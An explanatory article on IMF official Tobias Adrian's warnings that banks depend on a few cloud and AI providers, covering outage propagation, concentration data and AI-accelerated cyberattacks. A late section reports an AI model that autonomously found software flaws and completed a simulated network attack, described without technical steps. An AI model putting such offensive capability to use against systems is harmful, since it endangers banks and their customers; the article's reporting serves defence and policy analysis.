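# Tobias Adrian on Finance's Dependence on a Few AI and Cloud Providers

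## What has Tobias Adrian warned about AI and cloud providers?

Tobias Adrian is a German-American economist who ran the Monetary and Capital Markets Department of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 2017 until 31 August 2026. The IMF lends to governments in difficulty and monitors the world economy. During those years he warned several times that banks, markets and payment systems rely on a small number of outside technology companies, so trouble at one could affect many institutions at once. He made the point about cloud computing in 2021, and by 2026 he had extended it to the companies that supply data and artificial intelligence (AI) models.

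Adrian, a financial economist, earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and became a senior vice president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where he worked on monetary policy and crisis management, according to the IMF's biography, *Tobias Adrian* (2025). In November 2016, the IMF announced that he would become its Financial Counsellor and head the department (IMF, 2016). In that post he also led the Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR), the IMF's twice-yearly assessment of risks to the world financial system.

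On 8 June 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, announced that Adrian had decided to step down at the end of August (*Tobias Adrian to leave the IMF in August*, Financial Nigeria, 2026). He seems to have kept some tie to the Fund, because Jeffery (2026) calls him an "IMF adviser" in *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, an interview Risk.net published on 26 November. His main statements about technology providers all date from before he left, when he still headed a department.

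### What financial firms buy from these companies

Financial institutions used to run most of their own computers, but many now rent computing power. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes a move from in-house systems to cloud services that one company offers to many customers at scale. A cloud provider owns data centres and sells computing power, storage and software over a network. A bank may use these services for anything from its mobile app to its overnight risk calculations. A data provider sells data used in decisions, such as market prices or credit records. A model provider trains an AI model and charges customers to use it. The customer's software usually sends the model a document or question over the internet and receives an answer. If the model becomes unreachable, whatever the bank built on it stops working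 or falls back on an older method.

The suppliers also depend on one another. *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) describes how the largest cloud companies invest in leading AI laboratories, which buy data capacity from them. A bank that rents its computing from one firm and its AI model from another may therefore unknowingly depend on the same data centres for both.

Regulators call any such supplier a third-party provider: an outside company that supplies a service a financial institution relies on. Provider concentration means that many institutions rely on the same few of them. Maijoor, in *Europe's digital autonomy*, gives a Dutch central banker's account of how this comes about. Relying on one cloud company is efficient and brings access to new services, so European institutions have entrusted more and more of their technology to a limited number of firms. Each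 decision makes sense for the institution that takes it. (The term has nothing to do with the concentration of stock markets in a few large companies, although some of the same companies turn up in both discussions.)

Adrian warns that provider concentration can turn an ordinary operational problem into a systemic one, because the institutions that would normally step in for a competitor in trouble may be disrupted for the same reason. Systemic risk is the risk that a disruption impairs the financial system as a whole and harms the wider economy, and most computer failures are far less serious than that. Concentration also doesn't automatically create a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. A bank with a working alternative can lose its provider and continue operating. This depends on its operational resilience, the ability to keep critical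 services running, or restore them quickly, during a disruption.

### From cloud companies to AI models

Adrian made an early version of the argument on 16 June 2021, in a speech to the European Parliament's FinTech Working Group. The speech, *BigTech in Financial Services* (Adrian, 2021), was about BigTech, the large conglomerates from social media, telecommunications, internet search and online retail that were moving into finance. Much of it deals with how to regulate these companies when they offer financial services themselves, and in particular whether rules should apply to the company or to the activity.

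Adrian gave cloud computing as a reason to worry about a technology company even if it never takes a deposit or makes a loan. He drew on the FSB, which had identified several ways BigTech could affect financial stability. Small financial businesses inside a technology group could grow very fast and become large in total. Partnerships with regulated banks could magnify the risks. A technology company could also provide a service, such as cloud computing, that is ancillary to finance but that finance cannot do without. Adrian cited a Bank of England survey in which most British banks and insurers relied on the same two cloud providers, and argued that the failure of one firm or service could hurt markets, consumers and financial stability. He said that BigTech companies might already be "too-critical-to-fail" in some respects. *BigTech in Financial Services*, Santander's summary of the speech,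 also highlights that phrase.

The phrase adapts "too big to fail", which usually describes banks so large that governments rescue them from collapse. A failing bank hurts others mainly because it owes them money, whereas a cloud provider's failure stops other companies' work and can happen even when the provider is financially sound. Bank regulators have long experience with the first problem but less with the second.

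Regulators also feared that a glitch at one cloud company could hit many banks, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported that August. FINRA, which oversees Wall Street brokers, had just published a report on cloud use ahead of possible rule changes, and it cautioned that switching providers is easier to recommend than to do. Banks and technology firms disputed the premise. A Google Cloud director argued that the cloud can do more for a bank's security than the bank's own arrangements. If that is true, moving to a shared provider makes each bank safer day to day, but a failure at that provider may still affect all of them at once.

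Adrian's next dated statement is a speech, *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Financial Markets and Financial Stability*, given at the Bund Summit in Shanghai on 6 September 2024 (Adrian 2024). By then the public release of chatbots and other generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had changed the discussion of AI. The speech is mostly about trading. Adrian considered how AI speeds up back-office work and research, how it might draw computer-driven investors into less liquid markets, and whether autonomous trading systems were close (he thought they were still far off). He also discussed the risk of sudden market breaks, citing the sell-off in Japanese and American shares a month earlier and the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

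Adrian raised provider concentration briefly in the Shanghai speech, which focused mainly on the speed of trading. He observed that a handful of third parties supply critical AI services, and that the resulting interdependencies deserve regulators' attention, especially for how markets would function in a significant outage. This goes beyond his 2021 argument by addressing dependence on AI itself and the potential harm to the working of markets.

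### Two statements in the summer of 2026

Adrian returned to AI twice within about three weeks in 2026, with a noticeably different emphasis each time. On 30 June he took part in a panel on AI and financial stability at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. His prepared text, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), addresses whether the high valuations of AI companies are a source of systemic risk and how AI is changing lending, trading and risk management.

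He ended with three conclusions for policymakers. Firms and supervisors need clarity about who is accountable when an AI system supports or partly replaces human judgment. They need to watch speed, because AI shortens the time between information and action and could amplify stress in markets with weaker safeguards. They also need to close what he called the "explainability gap", so that supervisors understand automated lending and trading well enough to assess the controls around them. He did not mention provider concentration anywhere in the remarks.

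At Sintra, Adrian treated model providers as businesses that might struggle to make money, because they compete with one another and with open-source models that anyone can use. That is almost the opposite of a worry about dependence, since a customer with several rival suppliers should be able to leave one of them, though a bank might not be able to do so quickly enough in an emergency. When he spoke of weak points, he meant smaller institutions and those in countries with less technology, which attackers might target because their defences lag behind.

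Adrian's fullest statement of the warning came in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, an IMF blog article published on 23 July under his name alone (Adrian, 2026). In the part on infrastructure and operations, he wrote: "The main risk stems from concentration of critical services and shared dependencies." He added that AI tools often depend on the same handful of cloud, data or model companies, and that a disruption at a critical one "could affect many institutions simultaneously".

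Adrian thinks institutions will not correct the problem by themselves because such dependencies "may be invisible at the company level". A bank knows which provider it has hired, but not necessarily how many of its competitors have hired the same one, or whether the clearing house that settles its trades (the body that stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the deal) runs on the same machines. Even a careful bank can therefore judge its own contract acceptable and miss the risk created by many similar contracts across the system. Adrian added that regulators could make the problem worse by implicitly favouring a short list of approved AI suppliers.

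Adrian spoke in 2021 of the failure of a firm or service, and in 2024 of an outage. In July 2026 he also named three kinds of trigger, writing of a disruption "whether technical, cyber‑related, or geopolitical". A technical disruption might be a faulty software update or a loss of power at a data centre. A cyber-related disruption is an attack, a subject that an IMF blog of May 2026 and an IMF Note of June 2026 discuss at length. As an example of a geopolitical disruption, Maijoor says the provider's own government could order it to halt its service. Better engineering at the provider would not help a European bank in that case, since the halt would not be caused by a technical fault.

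### How much weight he gives it

Adrian called provider concentration "the main risk" only within infrastructure and operations. He did not rank it above AI-driven trading or AI-assisted cyberattacks, which the article discusses separately. The second of the three priorities that open the article covers both dependencies on providers and trading strategies that move together. Adrian also worded his warning cautiously, writing that shared dependencies "can create" systemic vulnerabilities and that a disruption "could" affect many institutions. He did not estimate the probability or cost of such a disruption.

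Adrian has two other concerns about AI and the same few large companies, both distinct from provider concentration. At Sintra, he warned that hyperscalers are borrowing heavily to build data centres whose equipment may become obsolete before the debt falls due, which could cause trouble if AI earnings, and the share prices that depend on them, disappoint. He also warns that many AI trading models may respond to the same signal in the same way and so turn a dip in prices into a rout. Such a rout could happen even with every provider working perfectly, whereas provider concentration causes harm when a service stops.

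AI has a modest place among the financial risks that Adrian's department presented. According to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), officials at the April 2026 GFSR briefing named the main vulnerabilities as public and private debt, the difficulty of refinancing it, the ties between banks and their governments, and the growing presence of leveraged investors in bond markets. AI and cybersecurity came up separately. Jeffery's summary of the November interview similarly lists fiscal strains, leverage and geopolitical risks before vulnerabilities from AI and tokenisation (the recording of assets as digital tokens).

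Adrian has held his concern about finance's dependence on a few AI and cloud providers for at least five years, but has given it very different amounts of space. It was a supporting point in 2021 and a passing mention in 2024. He left it out of a speech at Sintra in June 2026, then made it central to part of an article in July. The omission at Sintra was probably partly due to the talk's structure, which covered valuations and then lending, trading and risk management, leaving no natural place for infrastructure. Still, he was speaking to central bankers about AI and financial stability, and the three main messages he chose for them were about other things.

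### Whose view it is

A New Zealand finance site reprinted Adrian's July article under his name but introduced it with the words "The IMF says", presenting it as the IMF's position. The article, like his speeches of 2021, 2024 and June 2026, gives the view of a senior official, published by his employer while he was in office. His views carry much more weight than a private opinion because he directed the department that analyses these risks, but they do not commit the IMF's member countries or the Executive Board that represents them.

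Papers by IMF staff have a similar standing, and here the Fund says so explicitly. In a staff note on BigTech from its Fintech Notes series, the IMF (2022) states that the authors' views "do not necessarily represent the views of the IMF". When Adrian writes with colleagues, the argument belongs to all of them, and readers cannot tell which sentences are his.

The GFSR carries more institutional weight because the IMF publishes it under its own name rather than an official's. Formally, though, it is a survey by IMF staff, and its views are theirs, not necessarily those of the Executive Directors or their national authorities. In his Shanghai speech, Adrian announced that the next GFSR would have a chapter on AI and capital markets. That report came out in October 2024 under the title "Steadying the Course: Uncertainty, Artificial Intelligence, and Financial Stability", according to the IMF's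 *Transcript of Global Financial Stability Report October 2024 Press Briefing* (2024). The chapter's findings are those of the IMF staff who prepared the report under Adrian, not his alone.

Since his departure, others have spoken for the IMF. The department's deputy director, Athanasios Vamvakidis, answered press questions at the launch of the October 2026 GFSR. *IMF答一财* (葛, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the three near-term dangers that the report put first: a market correction driven by AI, a jump in government bond yields, and cyber threats. Two days later, Georgieva wrote that an operational disruption at a critical node of the financial system could grow into a broader shock to confidence. Her point is close to Adrian's, but she made it in a passage about cyberattacks, and the critical node could as easily be a payment system as a cloud provider.

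## How could one provider's failure spread through finance?

A fault at a cloud or AI company has to pass through several stages before it harms the wider economy, and banks or central banks can stop it at most of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF Note published in June, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) outline a sequence in which many institutions lose a service at once, and the disruption then spreads to markets and weakens confidence. The steps in between depend largely on how banks pay one another.

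### From a broken service to a shortage of cash

If a data centre that several banks rent stops working, a bank that pays for a running copy of its systems in another region can switch to that copy, and its customers may notice little. The copy won't help if the same fault reaches it, as a bad software update can, or if the provider's regions all depend on one piece of management software and that software fails.

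When a provider fails, banks without a working backup lose whatever they ran on it. If that was an AI tool for summarising documents, staff can read the documents themselves. Losing the system that releases payments is much worse. Staff can phone through a few dozen very large payments, but they can't process millions of card transactions by hand. Trading has a similar limit. In a chapter of its October 2024 Global Financial Stability Report, the IMF warned that AI models might shut down in an event unlike anything in their training data, leaving people to handle a huge number of trades.

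If the lost functions are important enough, financial activity begins to stall. A bank that cannot check its positions stops quoting prices, and a lender that cannot run credit checks stops approving loans. A day without prices can do much more damage than a day without new mortgages. Computer-driven trading makes up about 70% of trading in American shares, according to the IMF, and a few firms tend to dominate the markets where it is most common. If several of those firms lost the same service, the remaining buyers and sellers would find it harder to trade without moving the price.

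A provider's failure can spread through payments to banks that never used that provider. Banks cover much of each day's outgoing payments with money that arrives the same day. If the failure leaves one bank able to receive payments but not send them, cash builds up there and the banks expecting it run short. They can draw on their reserves, borrow, or delay their own payments, but delaying passes the shortage on to whoever they were due to pay.

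The economists Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft documented this sequence in *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022). An attack disrupted a technology company for several days, and some American banks that used it sent fewer payments, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time. Other banks therefore received less than they expected. The banks that were short used their reserves or borrowed, which kept the effects from spreading further.

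Central bank lending works well at this point because the missing money still exists but is in the wrong place. In November 1985 a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from passing on government bonds to their buyers, while it still had to pay for the bonds coming in. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. Such a loan gives the borrower time, but it doesn't restart the failed computers. It also can't be made unless the central bank's own systems and its link to the borrower are working.

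The last stage, and the hardest to predict, is a loss of confidence. Depositors who cannot see their balances may not know whether the bank has a computer problem or is insolvent, and may withdraw their money as soon as the service returns. Other banks may hold back cash as a precaution. Lending helps here too, but people mainly need the service restored and records they can trust.

The IMF's 2024 chapter argues that if capital markets came to rely too heavily on a handful of AI providers, losing them could cause stress comparable to the failure of a clearing house. The comparison fits in one respect, since traders could not replace either one on the day it failed. But a clearing house also holds its members' collateral, so its failure would cause direct financial losses as well as interrupting work.

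### Sharing a technology and depending on one supplier

Adrian and colleagues distinguish between institutions that share a technology and institutions that depend on the same supplier. Thousands of firms may run the same operating system or open-source code on their own machines. Any flaw is in every copy, but each firm installs its own repairs and restarts its own computers. When firms buy a service from one company, that company's failure interrupts the service for all of them, and they cannot repair it themselves. Adrian and colleagues treat this dependence as a "distinct systemic channel" that can create single points of failure.

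Shared software and a shared supplier can both cause a common-mode failure, in which several institutions fail together because they rely on the same component or provider. The two differ most in how institutions recover. A flaw in shared software may require thousands of separate repairs, though firms that updated early or late may escape it. When a shared supplier fails, one repair can restore service to everyone, but until then each customer depends on substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully it can replace the failed provider.

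A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off between each bank's safety and the system's. In it, 100 banks each run their own systems, which are down on 1% of days, or three to four days a year. About one bank is down on an average day. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more banks are down on the same day is effectively zero, at about 2.5 in 10^20.

If all 100 banks move to one provider that is down on only 0.5% of days, each bank halves its downtime, and its managers can reasonably call the move an improvement. But all 100 now fail together nearly two days a year, and their customers have no working competitor to turn to.

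If four equally reliable providers each serve 25 banks, each bank is down as often as it would be with one provider, and the average number of banks down on a given day is also the same. Outages become four times as common, with some group of 25 down on about 2% of days. But at least half of the banks fail together only about once in 18 years, and all 100 fail together on fewer than one day in a billion. The rest of the system has a better chance of absorbing these more frequent partial failures than a rare complete one.

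These numbers are based on the assumptions that the four providers fail independently and that every bank's lost function is equally important. Both are doubtful in real finance. Losing one clearing house could matter more than losing 25 small banks.

### How concentrated the supply is

According to the 2020 Bank of England survey that Adrian cited in his 2021 speech, more than 70% of British banks and 80% of insurers used just two companies for rented computing infrastructure. Worldwide, he said, two BigTech companies provided 52% of cloud services, and four provided more than two-thirds.

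More recent British surveys measure concentration differently, by counting the suppliers that financial firms name. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of those named for cloud computing, 44% for models and 33% for data.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, published the next edition of the survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. The three largest companies now account for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators caution against direct comparison with earlier surveys because the respondents and scope changed, so some of the rise from 73% may not be real. The count also doesn't show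 how much important work each relationship supports, because a bank's trial project counts as much as its payment system.

The best recent figures on financial firms' use of AI models come from an international survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Among financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These shares add up to 183%, so many firms must use more than one provider's models. That could limit the harm if one provider failed, but a firm that uses one model for writing software and another for answering customers may not be able to swap them. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the firms surveyed.

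How much damage an AI outage could do depends on what firms use AI for. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems in the latest British survey but 53% of those that firms consider most important to their business, up from 35% in 2024. These most important systems are only about 7% of the total. According to DIGIT, no more than 9% of respondents use, or plan to use within a year, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Most firms could probably lose their AI agents for a day and still pay, trade and lend. Losing the cloud services those agents run on would be more serious for firms that also run their core systems there.

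Adrian and colleagues point out that authorities also have few standard measures of concentration, and that coverage is uneven across countries. As a result, supervisors may not see the shared dependencies that individual firms miss.

### When the model depends on the cloud

Using several model suppliers gives less protection than it seems to if they all run on the same cloud. Cloud companies' investments in AI laboratories, which Georgieva described, are one way suppliers come to share a cloud. In *Big techs' AI empire*, economists Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, report that big technology companies supplied 33% of the capital that AI firms raised in 2023, and nearly 67% of the capital raised by firms making generative AI.

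If an AI developer trains and runs its models on its investor's machines, an outage there takes the developer offline and cuts off every bank that uses its models. The outage spreads because of the hosting, not the ownership stake. The investment adds a financial risk, because an investor in difficulty may cut the funding or computing credit the developer depends on. Some developers sell the same model through several clouds, so customers who have arranged access through more than one are less exposed to an outage.

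In the invented example, if all four providers rent from a single data-centre company that is down on 0.1% of days, all 100 banks go down together about once every three years instead of practically never.

Gambacorta and Shreeti expect the layers to grow closer. They describe a "cloud-model-data loop" in which control of computing power helps a company build better models, the models attract users, and the users generate data that improve the next models. Three companies already hold nearly 75% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. High fixed costs keep smaller competitors out, and fees for moving data off a cloud discourage customers from leaving. The strength of the loop is uncertain because it depends on how much each extra piece of data improves a model. Cheaper training could also let new developers in.

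### What real outages have done

The IMF chapter reproduces figures from Parametrix, an insurance company that tracks cloud outages, showing 205.3 hours of critical disruption in 2023, up from 133.5 in 2022. The totals include severe slowdowns as well as complete stoppages. Two years are too few to establish a trend, and the totals don't show which customers lost service or whether they had backups.

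On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines one by one, so some customers needed days to recover. Some customers of Commonwealth Bank in Australia could not transfer money, and the London Stock Exchange's news service stopped publishing, though trading on the exchange continued. Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, with about $1.15 billion of that in banking, but no general shortage of cash followed.

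The CrowdStrike case has features of both sides of the IMF Note's distinction. The crashed computers belonged to the customers, as in a failure of shared technology, but one supplier had changed them all within minutes. Automatic updates removed the variation that usually lets some users of common software escape a flaw.

An outage at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, was a clearer case of dependence on a supplier. On 20 October 2025, two automated programs that maintained the internet address of a database service in its Virginia data centres interfered with each other and left the address blank. Amazon restored the address in about three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours because other services relied on the database. The fault disrupted banking as far away as Britain, where Lloyds Bank customers had trouble reaching their accounts. Users of the American trading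 apps Robinhood and Coinbase had the same problem. The outage did not frighten investors, and American share prices rose that day.

In both cases the damage stopped at the second or third stage of the chain. Firms lost functions and some payments stalled, but banks did not run short of cash on a scale that threatened others. Backups and the continued operation of the main payment and settlement systems helped limit the damage.

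Adrian and colleagues cite two other episodes to show that operational trouble can reach core markets, though neither began at a commercial cloud or AI provider. On 27 February 2025, a hardware defect stopped much of TARGET, the system euro area central banks run for settling large payments and securities trades. The outage lasted most of the business day, and the operators switched to a backup only after they had worked out what was wrong. In August 2023, a technical fault in the Bank of England's settlement system delayed large payments, including those for house purchases, for several hours.

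These episodes show what happens when a system that everyone needs stops, so they are good evidence for the later part of the chain. They are weak evidence for Adrian's concern about private technology companies. If anything, they show that an institution can create a single point of failure while running its own system. Moving such a system to a cloud provider might make it more reliable, but would also expose it to anything that could stop that provider.

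### Could firms simply switch?

No cloud or AI outage has yet caused a financial crisis, which is some evidence that the risk is limited. The IMF judged in 2024 that the stability risks from AI in capital markets appeared contained, partly because firms had adopted it cautiously. But the outages on record mostly lasted hours and happened when markets were fairly calm, so they are much weaker evidence about a week-long failure, or one on a day when investors are already selling and banks are reluctant to lend to one another. A 15-hour outage that was a nuisance in October 2025 could have been far more damaging in the panic of March 2020.

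Competition among AI suppliers, which Adrian described at Sintra, is a separate reason for optimism. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to the IMF chapter, the growing number of open models may break the dominance of a few developers. A bank that runs one of these models on its own machines can keep using it even if the developer goes offline or out of business. If the bank runs the model on a rented cloud, it still depends on the cloud provider.

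Switching to another AI model can take only a small software change, but making the new model fit for use in a bank takes longer. Staff have to rewrite instructions, test the model on their own cases, check how it handles confidential data and get it approved by the people responsible for risk. Wraight reports that only 24% of British firms claim deep knowledge of their outside suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves, and that 54% already struggle to apply their usual model checks to models they buy. The second-largest provider might also lack the capacity to serve everyone if most of the largest provider's customers switched to it on the same morning.

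The value of a competitor therefore depends on how the provider fails. If a provider goes bankrupt after months of visible trouble or gradually raises its prices, customers have time to move. If it stops without warning and returns 15 hours later, a replacement that takes three weeks to approve will come too late, so the bank needs an alternative it has already tested. Cloud services are even harder to replace, because the bank must move its data and rebuild the connections between its systems.

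Of the British firms in the 2026 survey, 40% rated critical dependencies on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years, according to Wraight. These figures reflect opinion rather than the probability of a failure, but the opinions come from the firms that would have to make the switch.

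## How does AI change the cyber risk of shared providers?

The outages of 2024 and 2025 were accidents that happened on fairly calm days. An attacker could wait for a bad day in the markets to disable a shared provider, and could also try to destroy the backups. The IMF studied that danger before AI had much to do with it, and Adrian's 2026 warnings draw on that work.

### What the IMF estimated in 2024

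The IMF's April 2024 Global Financial Stability Report included a chapter titled *Cyber Risk: A Growing Concern for Macrofinancial Stability*, based on records of more than 170,000 incidents at about 90,000 companies. Attacks had almost doubled since before the COVID-19 pandemic, though better reporting may account for part of the rise. Nearly one in five incidents hit a financial firm, and about half of those were at banks.

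Most incidents cost little, with a median direct loss of about $0.4 million and three-quarters of losses below $2.8 million. The staff worried more about rare, enormous losses. To estimate them, they used a statistical method for extremes, which models the largest loss that any one firm in a country suffers in a year. Under the conditions of 2021, the largest loss at a financial firm would be about $152 million in a typical year and $2.2 billion in one year out of ten. The one-in-ten figure for 2017 was about $300 million. These estimates are rough because losses of this size are so rare.

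They also include only a single firm's losses. An attack on a shared provider would hit many firms at once. The staff described three channels through which a cyber incident could threaten the whole system.

One is lost confidence, and the staff found mild signs of it in American data. At smaller banks, deposits were about 5% lower some six quarters after an attack. No cyberattack had yet caused a serious bank run. The staff also calculated that, of about 80 large banks around the world, about 60% would fall below the regulatory minimum for cash and easily sold assets if customers withdrew a quarter of their retail deposits.

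IMF staff also pointed to the lack of substitutes, counting "key cloud service providers" among the hard-to-replace institutions, along with central banks and clearing houses. The IMF's cyber work therefore covered the cloud side of Adrian's concern two years before he stated it most fully.

The remaining channel is interconnection, which can be financial, as when banks lend to one another, or technical, as when they run the same software. More than half of the technology suppliers to the world's most important banks served at least two of them. In late 2023 criminals attacked Trellance, a little-known cloud company, with ransomware (software that locks data until the victim pays). The attack caused outages at about 60 American credit unions, which are small lenders owned by their members. That November a similar attack on the American arm of China's largest bank had briefly disrupted trading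 in US government bonds. Neither case became systemic, and the IMF staff wrote that no cyber incident had done so yet.

### Old attacks at a new speed

The 2024 chapter discussed AI only briefly, mainly as a way to write more convincing scams and to detect them. Two people who worked on the chapter, Rangachary Ravikumar and Mahvash Qureshi, later wrote with Adrian about a different problem. In May 2026 Adrian, Tamas Gaidosch and Ravikumar published *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* on the IMF's blog. The June Note, which the three wrote with Qureshi and Marina Moretti, develops the same argument at length.

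When software has a flaw, its maker has to learn of it and write a repair, known as a patch, which each user then has to install. Until then, attackers who find the flaw can use it. Finding flaws used to take scarce experts a long time, which limited how many an attacker could use. An AI model that searches code quickly and cheaply removes much of that limit, but banks still need time to test a patch before they trust it on a payment system.

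Adrian and colleagues worry about "the scale effects AI can unleash across common technologies", though they don't expect AI to bring many new kinds of attack. If hundreds of institutions run the same operating system or rent from the same cloud company, an attacker who discovers one weakness may quickly get into all of them. According to the IMF blog article, relying on a few software platforms, cloud providers or AI models increases the damage from any one weakness.

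This weakens the protection of having several providers. Four cloud companies are unlikely to lose power on the same day by chance. But if all four use the same flawed component, an attacker who knows about the flaw can attack them all at once.

### How much faster?

Much of the evidence that the race between attackers and defenders is getting faster comes from companies that sell protection against attacks. Two of the figures in the IMF Note come from CrowdStrike, the security company whose update crashed millions of computers in 2024. It reported that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025, and that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the network. Both figures depend on which attacks CrowdStrike observes, and the 89% also depends on which attackers it counts as using AI.

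The Note also charts the time between a flaw's public disclosure and the first confirmed attack that uses it, using data from the tracking website Zerodayclock.com. That time has fallen sharply since 2018. A growing share of exploited flaws are "zero-days", defined in the chart as flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure. Telling banks to install patches faster would help very little with these flaws, because the attack comes before most users know there is anything to install. Building networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest does help.

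Newer figures also show attackers exploiting flaws quickly. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to write a patch before attackers struck. In 2021 the share was less than half that, and makers typically had close to 300 days. Rapid7, another security vendor, found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Defenders are much slower. The rating agency Moody's found that known flaws stay exposed for 87 days (DIGIT, 2026, *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds*).

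The comparison with 2021 probably exaggerates the change. Vamvakidis and Wu published on 13 October, the 286th day of the year, so no flaw disclosed in 2026 could yet have gone 300 days before its first attack. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, the 2026 figures don't yet include the flaws that take longest to be attacked. All of these figures also leave out flaws that nobody ever exploits.

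AI also can't explain the whole trend, which began before attackers had models good enough to help much. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. Google has unusually good data on this, but it also sells cloud computing and security.

Faster attacks put pressure on defenders to take risks. *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 central banks were monitoring a threat so urgent that security agencies told organisations to update their systems immediately or take them offline. A hurried update can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's did, and taking a payment system offline stops payments, as an attack would.

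### Claude Mythos and the buffer that was meant to erode

The IMF's main example of the new capabilities is Claude Mythos Preview. The AI company Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of what it could do in cybersecurity. In testing, it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network without human help.

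Mythos gained these abilities through general improvements in programming and reasoning, without Anthropic training it specifically for this work. Any company building a better programming assistant might therefore produce a model with the same abilities. OpenAI announced specialised models with broadly similar abilities soon afterwards.

Adrian, Gaidosch and Ravikumar wrote in May that the danger was still limited because few people had access to models this strong, and because the closed software written specially for finance was harder to attack than open-source code, which anyone can read. They expected both protections "to erode quickly" as abilities spread and models leaked.

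The first buffer depended largely on the choices of a few companies. According to the IMF article, OpenAI restricted the cyber version of its GPT-5.5 model, much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos. But neither company could stop another developer from building a model with similar abilities and releasing it more freely.

Restrictions would offer little protection once a model of that strength was open-weight, because people who download a model can alter it and the developer cannot take it back. Adrian and his two co-authors doubted that temporary containment could replace lasting defences, but they did not estimate how long containment would last. A few months' delay would give a bank time to fix known weaknesses but not to replace an old core system.

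Adrian and colleagues argue that many existing defences would still work even with wider access, because the main danger is faster and more frequent attacks. They say firms need to strengthen these defences and apply them more widely. They don't rule out a more fundamental overhaul within a few years, since AI development is so uncertain.

The other buffer is harder to judge. The IMF Note highlights two old flaws that Mythos found, the 27-year-old one and a 16-year-old one that more than two million automated tests had missed. Both were in open-source programs, so they are weak evidence about closed financial software. But Adrian and colleagues also report that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised programs written in languages that human attackers find difficult. Many banks still run such software, and its obscurity may protect them less than it used to.

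### Defence, and who can afford it

Defenders can use the same models. Adrian and colleagues describe financial firms using AI to detect unusual network behaviour, catch payment fraud, sort alerts and decide which systems to restore first. The most promising use for shared technology is finding flaws before attackers do. If a model finds a flaw in software that thousands of banks run, one patch can protect every bank that installs it.

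Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for this purpose. It gave selected partners in technology and finance access to Mythos for defensive work, along with $100 million in usage credits, and donated $4 million for open-source software security. By late August companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, and nobody had yet observed widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’ to global financial system*.

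Adrian and colleagues doubt that better defences will fully offset better attacks. An attacker needs only one way in, while AI tools do little for a bank without good data, connected systems and trained staff. Many institutions lack these, especially in poorer countries. A bank there may run the same global software as a bank in London but install patches later because it has fewer technicians. Supervisors are also stretched. Only 47% of the 74 emerging and developing economies surveyed by the IMF had a cyber strategy covering both the nation and its financial sector.

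Specialised software has mixed effects in poorer countries. Banks there often buy it from small local vendors, and its rarity gives some protection because AI tools are less effective against systems built for one customer. But small vendors also tend to take longer to fix flaws once they are found. Up to 2023, financial firms in rich countries, particularly the United States, reported more incidents than those in poorer ones. Greater exposure in poorer countries is therefore a forecast about where attackers will go as attacks become cheaper.

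Smaller firms face a similar problem. In the 2024 data, an attack cost small listed companies between 0.3% and almost 0.6% of their share value, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for listed companies generally. Attackers increasingly go through small suppliers to reach larger targets, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. A large bank with strong defences can therefore still be exposed through a small company that handles its customer letters.

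### The warning after Adrian

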